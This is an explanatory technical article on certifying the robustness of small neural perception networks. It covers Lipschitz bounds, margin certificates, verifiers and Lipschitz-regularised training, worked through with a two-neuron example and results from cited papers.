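# Lipschitz regularisation and neuron clipping in small neural perception networks

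## What it means for a small perception network to be robust and verified

Lipschitz regularisation and neuron clipping are two ways of making a neural network's output less sensitive to small disturbances of its input. Lipschitz regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with how steeply the output can change as the input changes. Neuron clipping caps the value that each hidden neuron can pass on. Both matter most for small networks that interpret images or sensor readings, because it may still be feasible to prove properties of a network that size by computer. The words *robust*, *certified* and *verified* mean different things, so it is not obvious what such a proof would establish.

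### From an image to an output

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, then adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies an activation function to z, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases. Afterwards they stay fixed, and the network is a function from one list of numbers to another. With ReLUs, that function consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks.

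A perception network takes in raw sensor data, usually an image, and returns a label or an estimate. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a typical one, TaxiNet, which uses pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading error in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built a very small network for the same job, shrinking each camera picture to 8×16 grey pixels and using only 32 ReLU neurons.

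That network did well in 400 simulated runs. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.287 metres from the centre line, and never more than about a metre. The team then searched for disturbances that would make it fail. Changing each pixel by at most 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about seven grey levels out of 255, was enough to steer the aircraft off the taxiway within 26 successive images.

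Small changes to many pixels can shift a neuron's pre-activation a lot, because the pre-activation is a sum over those pixels. Each first-layer neuron in the taxiing network takes in a block of 64 pixels. If the weights have size 1 and every pixel in the block moves by 0.028 in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by 1.8. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, and typically moves the sum by about 0.2. Later layers can amplify the shift further. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), accordingly describes such adversarial perturbations as taking little computation to find but rarely arising by chance unless they are large.

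A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to work through the definitions by hand:

y = ReLU(2·x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 3

Let x₁ and x₂ be two sensor readings, and let a positive y mean "obstacle" and a negative y mean "clear". Both neurons are active at the input (1, 1), so near that input y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3. At (1, 1) itself, y = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The gradient (the list of slopes) is (2, 2), and its length is √8, or about 2.83. The nearest point to (1, 1) on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where y = 0, is (0.75, 0.75), at a distance of about 0.354.

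### Local robustness

For a classifier f the standard definition, in the form that Brau and colleagues give it, is that f is ε-robust at an input x if every input x′ within distance ε gets the same label:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x)

An estimate of position will nearly always move a little, so a regression output needs a tolerance δ as well:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Komendantskaya (2025) points out in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that a network cannot learn this property from data alone, because the definition covers every x′ in the region and almost none of those inputs occur in any data set. The property is also local, meaning that it concerns a single image x, so proving it for a thousand test images does not prove it for a new image from the camera.

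The definition also doesn't depend on the correct label, so if a network is wrong at x, robustness guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore usually report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which they can also prove robustness at a stated ε. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that some images lie between two classes, where a small change should change the label. Requiring robustness everywhere can therefore reduce accuracy.

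Two norms are commonly used to measure the distance. The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single input. For images, radii in the two norms differ greatly. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports a typical guaranteed radius of 1.02 in l2 for one of its networks, which corresponds to only 0.036 in l∞. The two radii differ by a factor of 28, the square root of the 784 pixels in a 28×28 image. An l2 ball allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them, while an l∞ ball allows every pixel to change by the full ε at once.

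In the two-neuron example, the boundary is 0.354 away in l2 but only 0.25 away in l∞, since lowering both readings by 0.25 brings y to zero. The claim "robust up to 0.3" is therefore true in l2 but false in l∞.

### The Lipschitz constant and the margin certificate

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, between the change in output and the change in input. Equivalently, it is the smallest number for which

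‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write the definition with one norm for the input and another for the output, which makes it plain that L has no value until someone has chosen both. For a function with a single output, the l2 constant equals the length of the longest gradient anywhere. (ReLU networks have no gradient exactly at their kinks, but the slopes on either side suffice.)

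Depending on which neurons are active, the gradient in the example is (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, 0). The longest has length 2.83, so L = 2.83 for input changes measured in l2. For changes measured in l∞, L is the largest sum of absolute slopes, which is 4.

A single score y can change sign only if it changes by at least |y|. An input change of length r changes the score by at most L·r, so the sign is guaranteed to stay the same when r is smaller than |y|/L. At (1, 1) this gives 1/2.83 = 0.354 in l2 and 1/4 = 0.25 in l∞, which are exactly the true distances.

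The certificate rarely matches the true distance to the boundary exactly. It does here because the function is at its steepest around (1, 1) and stays that steep all the way to the boundary. At the input (2, −1), the output and certificate are again 1 and 0.354, but the second neuron is inactive, so the slope is only 2 and the boundary is 0.5 away. A single global constant has to cover the steepest part of the input space, so it understates the network's robustness everywhere else.

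With several classes the network produces a score for each and predicts the highest. The margin m is the gap between the winning score and the runner-up. Suppose that L is the l2 Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores, and that the input changes by an amount of length r. Let a be the resulting change in the winning score and b the change in some rival's. The vector of scores moves by at most L·r, so a² + b² ≤ (L·r)². The worst case for the prediction is that the winner falls while the rival rises, which closes the gap by |a| + |b|. Under the constraint, that sum is largest when the two are equal, and then it is √2·L·r. The prediction therefore cannot change while

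r < m / (√2·L)

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this version in 2018. If the scores are 6, 4 and 1 and L is 2, the margin is 2 and the certified radius is 2/(√2 · 2), or about 0.71. The factor √2 is specific to the l2 norm. Brau and colleagues state a general form in which the factor depends on the norm. It becomes 2 when l∞ is used for both inputs and scores, because each score can move by the full L·r independently.

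Computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is intractable for most networks, so in practice people use a Lipschitz bound, a number provably at least as large. Overestimating L shrinks the radius, but the guarantee still holds. It no longer holds if the value used is an underestimate, such as the steepest gradient found in a random sample.

### Attacks, certificates and proofs

Three sorts of evidence go under the name of robustness, and papers do not always keep them apart.

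An attack searches for a counterexample, which is an input inside the allowed region that breaks the property. Finding one proves that the network is not robust there. If the search finds none, either there are none or the search missed them. For the example at (1, 1) with ε = 0.4 in l2, an attack that alters one reading at a time can lower y only to 0.2, so it reports no failure. But lowering both readings by 0.28, a change of length 0.396, gives y = −0.12.

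Real attacks are much better than this one, but they can also miss counterexamples. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs near the training examples while resisting attacks everywhere else, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks still missed. Similarly, Julian and colleagues' search found no perturbation at 0.027 per pixel that took the aircraft off the taxiway, but this does not show that none exists.

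A certificate from a Lipschitz bound proves robustness for every input within its radius. Once the bound is known, computing the certificate takes only one evaluation of the network and a division. The certificate does not determine whether the network is robust beyond that radius. If the only available bound for the example were 5, the certified radius would be 0.2, and the certificate would leave open whether the network is robust at ε = 0.3.

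A verifier can settle that case. It is a program that tries to prove that a particular network has a given property for every input in a region. Within 0.3 of (1, 1) in l2, both readings are at least 0.7, so neither neuron can switch off. The function is therefore linear throughout the region, and its lowest value is positive, at 1 − 2.83 × 0.3, or about 0.15. So the network is robust at 0.3, whatever the Lipschitz bound. At 0.4, a complete verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, would return a counterexample, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property. Even if its algorithm is sound, its code may not be, and Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to find bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

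Random testing and formal verification can give very different pictures of the same small network's robustness. Casadio and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs on images of clothing and road signs. When they tested random inputs from the regions around their images, they found no violations of the bounded-change property (the one with the tolerance δ). For the networks with ordinary training, the verifier Marabou proved this property for only 0.5% of the clothing images and none of the road signs. It proved that the label stays the same for 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of the road signs. These percentages are lower bounds on robustness, because an image without a proof may have a true counterexample nearby, or the verifier may not have finished. Even so, random testing gave almost no indication that the percentages would be so low.

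Robustness and verifiability are different properties of a network, and Brau and colleagues give an example of each without the other. Adversarial training, which feeds a network attacked examples, may make it very hard to fool, but there may still be no practical way to prove that it is robust. A linear classifier has an exact formula for an input's distance to the decision boundary, but if its margins are small, the formula proves that the classifier is fragile.

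### What counts as small, and why size matters

"Small" here means a few dozen to some tens of thousands of neurons. Several of the examples below come from the 2026 edition of the field's annual contest for verifiers, documented in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The sentence and aircraft-advisory networks do not process images, but they are standard reference points for size.

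| Network | Input | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing network of Julian and colleagues | 128 pixels | 32 |
| Image classifiers of Casadio and colleagues | 28×28 or 48×48 images | 100 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 numbers | 128 |
| ACAS Xu (collision-avoidance advice for aircraft) | 5 numbers | 300 |
| CORA (image classification) | 784 or 3,072 numbers | 1,750 |

Convolutional layers, which slide the same small set of weights across the picture, quickly increase the number of neurons. One such layer with 32 filters, applied at every position of a 32×32 image, has 32,768 neurons, although it may have under a thousand weights. The taxiing system in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) estimates the same two quantities as TaxiNet, but it uses full colour frames and has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. Julian and colleagues kept their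 network tiny partly so that Marabou would run faster on it.

The speed-up is possible because a ReLU is either on or off. If every neuron's state is known, the network is linear and the proof is easy, as in the example. A neuron whose pre-activation can fall on either side of zero within the region is unstable, and the verifier may have to treat both cases. With 32 unstable neurons there are about four billion on–off combinations, and with 300 there are about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid examining most of them, but no known method avoids this growth in general, and complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. According to the CORA benchmark, verifying a single instance can take multiple days for neural networks in general. The benchmark has a short time limit to encourage faster methods.

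A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. The same competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be proved let only one pixel vary. Over such a narrow range of inputs, most neurons can't switch between active and inactive. A verifier's work depends far more on the number of unstable neurons, which can still switch, than on the total number.

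## How a network's Lipschitz constant is bounded

Methods for bounding the Lipschitz constant L differ widely in computing time and tightness. The fastest multiplies a few matrix norms in a fraction of a second, but its bound can be a thousand times larger than L. Exact searches compute L itself but become too slow at around a hundred neurons.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

One way to find L for a ReLU network is to calculate the slope under every on–off pattern that can occur and take the largest. The two-neuron example, y = ReLU(2·x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 3, has four patterns and an L of √8, or about 2.83, but each extra neuron can double the number of patterns.

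There is probably no efficient way to compute L for every network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing L is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. An algorithm whose running time grew polynomially with the size of the network would therefore also solve many problems for which no such algorithm is known.

Scaman and Virmaux's proof starts from one of those problems, which is to choose numbers σ₁, …, σₙ between 0 and 1 that maximise the sum of squares (h₁·σ)² + (h₂·σ)² + …. The maximum always lies at a corner, where every σ is either 0 or 1. They build a network with one neuron for each σ and choose the weights so that the squared slope under each on–off pattern of the neurons equals the sum at the matching corner. Every pattern occurs for some input, so the square of the network's Lipschitz constant equals the maximum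 of the sum.

Many methods simplify the task by ignoring whether a given on–off pattern of neurons can occur. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, define K as the steepest slope over all patterns, possible or not, so the Lipschitz constant L is at most K. K can be larger than L. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so L = 1, but K = 2 because the impossible pattern in which both neurons are on has slope 2. Finding K by trying every pattern takes exponential time, so practical methods compute an upper bound on K instead.

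### The product bound

Let W₀, …, W_ℓ be the weight matrices of a network with ℓ hidden layers. By the chain rule, its matrix of slopes at an input x, the Jacobian, is

J(x) = W_ℓ · D_ℓ(x) · W_{ℓ−1} · … · D₁(x) · W₀

Each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of one layer's activations, which for a ReLU are 1 (on) or 0 (off). The norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. In l2 this is the spectral norm, or largest singular value. Two matrices applied in succession cannot lengthen a vector by more than the product of their norms, and the D matrices never lengthen anything. Therefore

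L ≤ ‖W_ℓ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖

The same argument covers tanh and sigmoid, whose slopes also stay between 0 and 1.

In the example, the first layer doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, so its norm is 2. The second layer has weights 1 and 2, so its norm is √(1² + 2²) = √5. The product bound is therefore 2√5, or 4.47, while the true constant is 2.83. At the input (1, 1), where the score is 1, this bound gives a certified radius of 1/4.47 = 0.224, although the decision boundary is 0.354 away.

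The product bound is loose here because the two layers are misaligned. The first layer doubles only changes in x₁, while the second responds most strongly to its other neuron. No input change gets the full effect of both layers, although the bound assumes that one does. Scaman and Virmaux show that the bound is exact only if each activation layer passes the most-amplified direction of one weight matrix on to the most sensitive direction of the next. In an idealised case, where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random, the bound is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer. For a network with five weight matrices, and so four activation layers between them, the total factor is about 100.

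"Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks: analysis and efficient estimation" compares the product bound with the true Lipschitz constant in networks with 20 neurons per layer. The networks were trained on a function of two inputs, which is few enough for a fine grid search to come close to the true constant. With four layers, the search found 6.56 and the product bound was 33. With ten layers, the search found 17.1 and the product bound was 19,248. The paper's own method, SeqLip, splits each weight matrix between the neighbouring activation layers and looks for the worst on–off pattern in each activation layer separately. It reduced the ten-layer bound to 2,463. An exhaustive search for the worst pattern is feasible up to about 20 neurons per layer. For wider layers, SeqLip uses a greedy search, which may miss the worst pattern, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a bound.

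Another refinement that keeps the guarantee, due to Combettes and Pesquet, writes each D as ½(I + Z), where I is the identity matrix and Z is a diagonal matrix with entries between −1 and 1. For one hidden layer, the bound becomes the average of ‖W₁W₀‖ and ‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖, which in the example is (2.83 + 4.47)/2 = 3.65. With ℓ hidden layers, the average has 2^ℓ terms, so the method is practical only for shallow networks.

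Pintore and Després's refinement applies to l∞ and l1. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, multiplies the matrices together and then takes the norm of the product. For l∞ changes in the example, the ordinary product bound is 2 × 3 = 6, while the absolute-value product is the row (2, 2), whose norm is 4. This equals L, so the certified radius rises from 0.167 to the true distance of 0.25. The method takes little more computation than a few matrix multiplications. It tightens the bound less when positive and negative weights would have cancelled, because taking absolute values removes the cancellation.

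How loose the product bound is also depends on the training, which may be able to make it much tighter.

### The norm of a convolution layer

A convolution is a linear map, so it has a matrix and a norm like any other linear layer, but the matrix has far more entries than the layer has weights. A layer with 32 filters of 3×3 pixels has 864 weights when its input is a colour image. For a 32×32 image, its matrix has 32,768 rows, 3,072 columns and about 100 million entries.

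Power iteration finds the norm without requiring the matrix to be written out. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by M and then by the transpose Mᵀ, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. With each repetition, v turns toward the direction that M amplifies most, and ‖Mv‖ approaches ‖M‖. Scaman and Virmaux observed that MᵀMv is the gradient of ½‖Mv‖², so standard deep-learning software can compute it for any linear layer, including a convolution.

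‖Mv‖ is the amplification of one particular vector, so it cannot exceed the maximum. Power iteration therefore approaches the norm from below, and a run that stops early gives a number that is not an upper bound.

Gram iteration approaches it from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing M by its Gram matrix MᵀM squares every singular value, so the largest one increasingly dominates the sum. After k such steps, the 2ᵏ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on ‖M‖. For the first layer of the example, whose true norm is 2, the two methods give:

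| Steps | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1)/√2 | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If this layer were the whole network, a certificate computed with 1.955 would give a radius about 2% too large. With several layers, the slack in the product bound may offset this error, but it is not guaranteed to. An underestimate does little harm in a training penalty, but the final certificate needs an upper bound.

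Gram iteration can stop at any step, and the most its bound can exceed the true spectral norm is known in advance. For a 64×64 matrix, the bound after k steps is at most 64^(1/2^(k+1)) times the true norm, so after five steps it is less than 7% too high. The matrix entries grow very quickly, so a program has to rescale them as it goes and undo the scaling at the end.

If a convolution's filters wrap around at the edges of the picture, the Fourier transform splits the layer's huge matrix into one small matrix per spatial frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The layer's norm is the largest norm among these small matrices. Most layers pad the picture with zeros instead. Their norm is at most that of a wrap-around convolution on a picture enlarged by a sufficient margin, so the same calculation on the enlarged picture gives an upper bound.

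### Semidefinite programming

The product bound treats each layer in isolation. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which analyses all the layers together. It describes the activation function φ only by its slope restriction, a lower and an upper limit on the slope of the line between any two points of its graph:

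α ≤ (φ(y) − φ(x)) / (y − x) ≤ β

For ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, α = 0 and β = 1 will do.

The example shows how this yields a bound. Suppose that the two inputs change by u₁ and u₂, and that the outputs of the hidden neurons change by a₁ and a₂ as a result. The pre-activations change by 2u₁ and u₂. By the slope restriction, a₁ lies between 0 and 2u₁, so a₁(2u₁ − a₁) cannot be negative. Nor can a₂(u₂ − a₂). The network's output changes by a₁ + 2a₂, and multiplying out confirms that

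8(u₁² + u₂²) − (a₁ + 2a₂)² = 4·a₁(2u₁ − a₁) + 16·a₂(u₂ − a₂) + 8(u₁ − a₁/2)² + 8(u₂ − a₂)² + (a₁ − 2a₂)²

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so the squared output change is at most 8 times the squared length of the input change. This proves L ≤ √8 ≈ 2.83. The bound is exact here, and it restores the full radius of 0.354.

LipSDP searches for such proofs automatically. It looks for the smallest number that can replace 8 such that, for some non-negative multipliers (here 4 and 16), the remainder is never negative. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that requires a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers can find its global optimum.

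LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, while LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but gives looser bounds. On the example, LipSDP-Layer gives 3.42, still well below the product bound. Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than both SeqLip and Combettes and Pesquet's method on networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits. LipSDP-Neuron is not exact in general, because it constrains each neuron separately. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it cannot give a bound below 2, because its constraints allow both neurons to be on together.

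Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which adds a constraint for every pair of neurons. This constraint is false in general. It requires the square of the difference between two neurons' output changes to be no larger than that difference times the difference between their pre-activation changes. If both pre-activations rise by 1 while one neuron is on and the other off, the outputs change by 1 and 0, and the constraint would require 1 ≤ 0. LipSDP-Network therefore does not guarantee a bound, and only the other two variants are safe to use in a certificate.

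LipSDP's main drawback is its computing time. For networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons, 28 seconds with 1,000 and 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network of 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes, but they did this by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which reintroduces some of the product bound's looseness. Convolutions are also slow to process because the method has to unroll them into ordinary layers.

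Later work has reduced the computation needed to solve the program. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split its large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. *ECLipsE* (2024) solves a sequence of small problems, one layer at a time, and reaches estimates comparable to LipSDP-Neuron's. A faster version replaces each small problem with a formula, and its estimates are comparable to LipSDP-Layer's. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP-based methods as much less scalable than the product bound.

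### Local bounds

At the input (2, −1) in the example, the exact global constant gives a certified radius of only 0.354, although the true distance is 0.5. A local constant, which covers only nearby inputs, gives a larger radius. The second neuron stays off for every input change shorter than 1, so the local constant within a ball of radius 0.5 is 2, and the certified radius becomes 1/2 = 0.5. A local bound holds only inside its region, so the certified radius cannot exceed the region's radius.

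*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang et al., 2022) computes local bounds for l∞ by enclosing the Jacobian over an input region. The method first finds a range for every pre-activation over that region. A neuron has slope 1 if its range is entirely positive and slope 0 if its range is entirely negative. An unstable neuron, whose range includes zero, may have any slope from 0 to 1.

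The method then works backwards from the output through the chain rule, keeping an upper and a lower limit for each entry of the Jacobian. At an unstable neuron, an entry J is multiplied by an unknown number between 0 and 1, so the result lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). Both limits have a kink, and the method replaces them with the tightest straight lines that still enclose them. An earlier method, RecurJac, used looser, horizontal lines in the hardest case. If time allows, a branch-and-bound search tightens the result by splitting an unstable neuron into its on and off cases and bounding each separately.

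On tiny networks, bounds can be checked against the exact local constant, which LipMIP computes by mixed-integer programming, an optimisation over on–off choices. For a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 32 neurons in each hidden layer, LipMIP found a constant of 12.13 in 16 seconds. Bound propagation gave an upper bound of 12.28 in 7 seconds, and the product bound was 24.31. With 64 neurons per hidden layer, LipMIP had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its best upper bound by then was 102.64, worse than the product bound of 33.02. Bound propagation gave 17.45 in 6 seconds, and branch and bound reduced this to 16.30.

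The bound also grows with the size of the region. For the same 64-neuron network, the bound without branching was 15.49, the exact value, when each input could change by 0.01. It was 17.45 for changes of 0.1 and 40.34 for changes of 0.2. The last figure is worse than the global product bound because many neurons become unstable in so large a region and the errors of the straight-line limits accumulate.

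On image networks the differences are far larger. Shi and colleagues averaged the local bounds over 100 test images from MNIST and from two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The figures for bound propagation are without branching:

| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Bound propagation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
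| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

With branching, the bound for the fully connected MNIST network fell to 397 in 52 seconds. This may still be too loose to be useful, because in l∞ the margin has to exceed twice the bound times the perturbation size. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, certifying robustness to a change of one grey level in every pixel requires a margin of about 3 with the bound of 397, and more than 8,000 with the bound of 1.05 million. Shi and colleagues note that their method has difficulty with networks of tens of convolutional layers and may become much looser in l2.

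For l2, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine semidefinite programming with local information. Their method goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. It bounds how quickly each pre-activation in the layer can change with the network's input, using a matrix carried over from the previous layers.
2. It evaluates the network at the centre of the region. The value there, plus or minus the region's radius times the bound from step 1, gives the range of each pre-activation.
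3. It replaces the general slope limits α and β with the smallest and largest slopes within that range. For a tanh neuron whose pre-activation stays between 1 and 2, the limits shrink from 0 and 1 to about 0.07 and 0.42.
4. It solves a small semidefinite program that involves only two consecutive weight matrices, or uses a formula instead, and updates the matrix for the next layer.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits never loosen the optimal bound of the full semidefinite program. The computing time of their method grows in proportion to the number of layers, and in their experiments the method was several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite programming. For very small regions, its bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. No valid local bound can be lower than this norm where the network is differentiable. Clipped neurons add another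 kind of flat region that local methods can use to tighten their bounds.

### Choosing a method

For a fully connected perception network with a few hundred neurons, LipSDP-Neuron can feasibly compute a single global bound, and a local method can then be run on individual images. For larger convolutional networks, only the product bound and bound propagation are feasible.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Workable network size |
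|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | Exact local constant, if it finishes | From seconds to no answer within 1,000 s | Around a hundred neurons |
| Product bound with power iteration | None if the iteration stops early | A few passes through each layer | Any |
| Product bound with Gram iteration | Global upper bound in l2 | A few matrix products per layer | Any, but very loose for deep networks |
| Absolute-value product | Global upper bound in l1 or l∞ | One matrix product per layer | Any fully connected network |
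| SeqLip | Global upper bound in l2 if the search is exhaustive | Exponential in the width of a layer | About 20 neurons per layer |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Global upper bound in l2 | 5 s for 500 neurons, 12 min for 3,000 | A few thousand neurons, or more if split |
| Jacobian bound propagation | Upper bound inside an l∞ region | 5 to 137 s per image | Convolutional networks of about six layers |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Upper bound inside an l2 ball | One small program or formula per layer | Deep fully connected networks |

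## How Lipschitz regularisation changes training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a task loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Lipschitz regularisation minimises a sum instead:

total loss = task loss + λ · penalty

The penalty grows with a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L, or with an estimate of L, and λ sets the penalty's weight in the training loss. Training is ordinary when λ = 0, but when λ is very large, the network that minimises the loss gives the same output for every input, because its L is then zero.

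*CLIP* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021) analyses the case where the penalty is the Lipschitz constant L itself. As the penalty weight λ rises, the optimal network's L never increases and its training loss never decreases. If some network can fit the training data perfectly and the optimal weights converge as λ approaches zero, they converge to a perfect fit with the smallest possible L.

L is intractable to compute, so practical methods penalise a substitute. Some use slopes measured at particular inputs, which can only underestimate L, and others use an upper bound on L. Both can make a network smoother, but only the methods that use an upper bound give a proven bound on L for the trained network.

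### Penalties on sampled slopes

The simplest substitute is the slope at the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

penalty = (‖∇f(x₁)‖² + … + ‖∇f(xₙ)‖²) / n

For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian replaces the gradient. The penalty flattens the function around the training data and has no direct effect elsewhere. In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(2·x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 3, if the training inputs are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), one neuron is on at each input and the slope is 2 at both. The penalty does not include the region where both neurons are on, where the slope is 2.83, so a certificate that used L = 2 would be false there.

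CLIP, short for Cheap Lipschitz Training, looks for steep places. It keeps a set of input pairs and penalises the steepest pair in the set:

penalty = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over the pairs (x, x′) in the set

For each small batch of training data, the algorithm does the following:

1. It moves both members of every pair a short way in the direction that increases the pair's ratio.
2. It computes the task loss on the batch and adds λ times the largest ratio among the updated pairs.
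3. It changes the weights by one step of gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step.

The penalty weight λ goes up a little when the training accuracy is above a chosen target and goes down otherwise, so the user chooses an accuracy instead of λ. CLIP takes little compute because step 1 can reuse much of the computation in step 3.

In a demonstration, Bungert and colleagues trained a network with one input to fit a curve from noisy points in three separate intervals. Without a penalty, the network oscillated strongly between the intervals. With λ = 10, it was very smooth but missed the true curve, particularly at the edges. With smaller values of λ, it came steadily closer to the curve without oscillating.

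They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons on the handwritten digits in MNIST, and a small convolutional network on the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. The pairs matched 6,000 images held back from training with noisy copies of them. The attack took 100 small steps towards a higher loss and could change each test image by up to 2 in l2 distance. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the target training accuracy in brackets. Weight decay is the usual penalty on large weights.

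| Data and training | Clean images | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 89.8 | 71.8 | 25.3 |
| MNIST, weight decay (90) | 89.7 | 71.9 | 24.8 |
| MNIST, CLIP (95) | 90.7 | 70.3 | 24.4 |
| MNIST, CLIP (90) | 91.6 | 78.0 | 36.2 |
| MNIST, CLIP (85) | 87.2 | 74.5 | 37.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 92.0 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, weight decay (85) | 85.4 | 34.2 | 10.2 |
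| Fashion-MNIST, CLIP (85) | 83.1 | 31.9 | 14.9 |

CLIP helped against the attack once the target was low enough for the penalty to matter. On clothing images, it did slightly worse than weight decay against random noise. The MNIST accuracies are low for an easy dataset, perhaps because the team tested the version of each network that had best resisted the attack during training. That version may not have been the most accurate.

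None of these networks has a certified upper bound on L, because the steepest pair found gives only a lower bound. The search can also get stuck. In the two-neuron example, the pair (2, −1) and (3, −1) has a ratio of 2. The second neuron is off at both points, so no small move raises the ratio, and step 1 leaves the pair where it is and does not find the larger slope of 2.83. Bungert and colleagues leave the convergence of the algorithm and any guarantees to future work.

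### Penalising the product bound

The product bound can serve as the penalty directly:

penalty = ‖W_ℓ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖

This product is a proven upper bound on L for the trained network, for any λ, provided that the final norms are computed with a method that gives upper bounds, such as Gram iteration.

The product bound may be a thousand times larger than L, and a penalty on such a loose bound would have little relation to the network's real steepness. Training can change how loose the bound is, because the looseness depends on the weights. Many different sets of weights give the same function with different product bounds.

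In the two-neuron example, the hidden neurons receive weights 2 and 1 and pass on their outputs with weights 1 and 2. Double the second neuron's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight. Since ReLU(2·x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₂), the function stays exactly the same:

y = ReLU(2·x₁) + ReLU(2·x₂) − 3

The first layer's norm is still 2, because that layer already doubled x₁. The second layer's norm falls from √5 to √2. The product bound falls from 4.47 to 2√2 = 2.83, which is the true constant, and the certified radius at (1, 1) rises from 0.224 to the true distance of 0.354.

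The task loss is the same before and after this rescaling, so for any positive λ the total loss is lower with the second set of weights. Raising the smaller incoming weight does not change the penalty as long as it does not exceed the larger one, and lowering the outgoing weight reduces the penalty. Gradient and pair penalties are the same for both sets of weights, because they depend only on the function the network computes. A network trained with CLIP may therefore be smooth and still have a very loose product bound.

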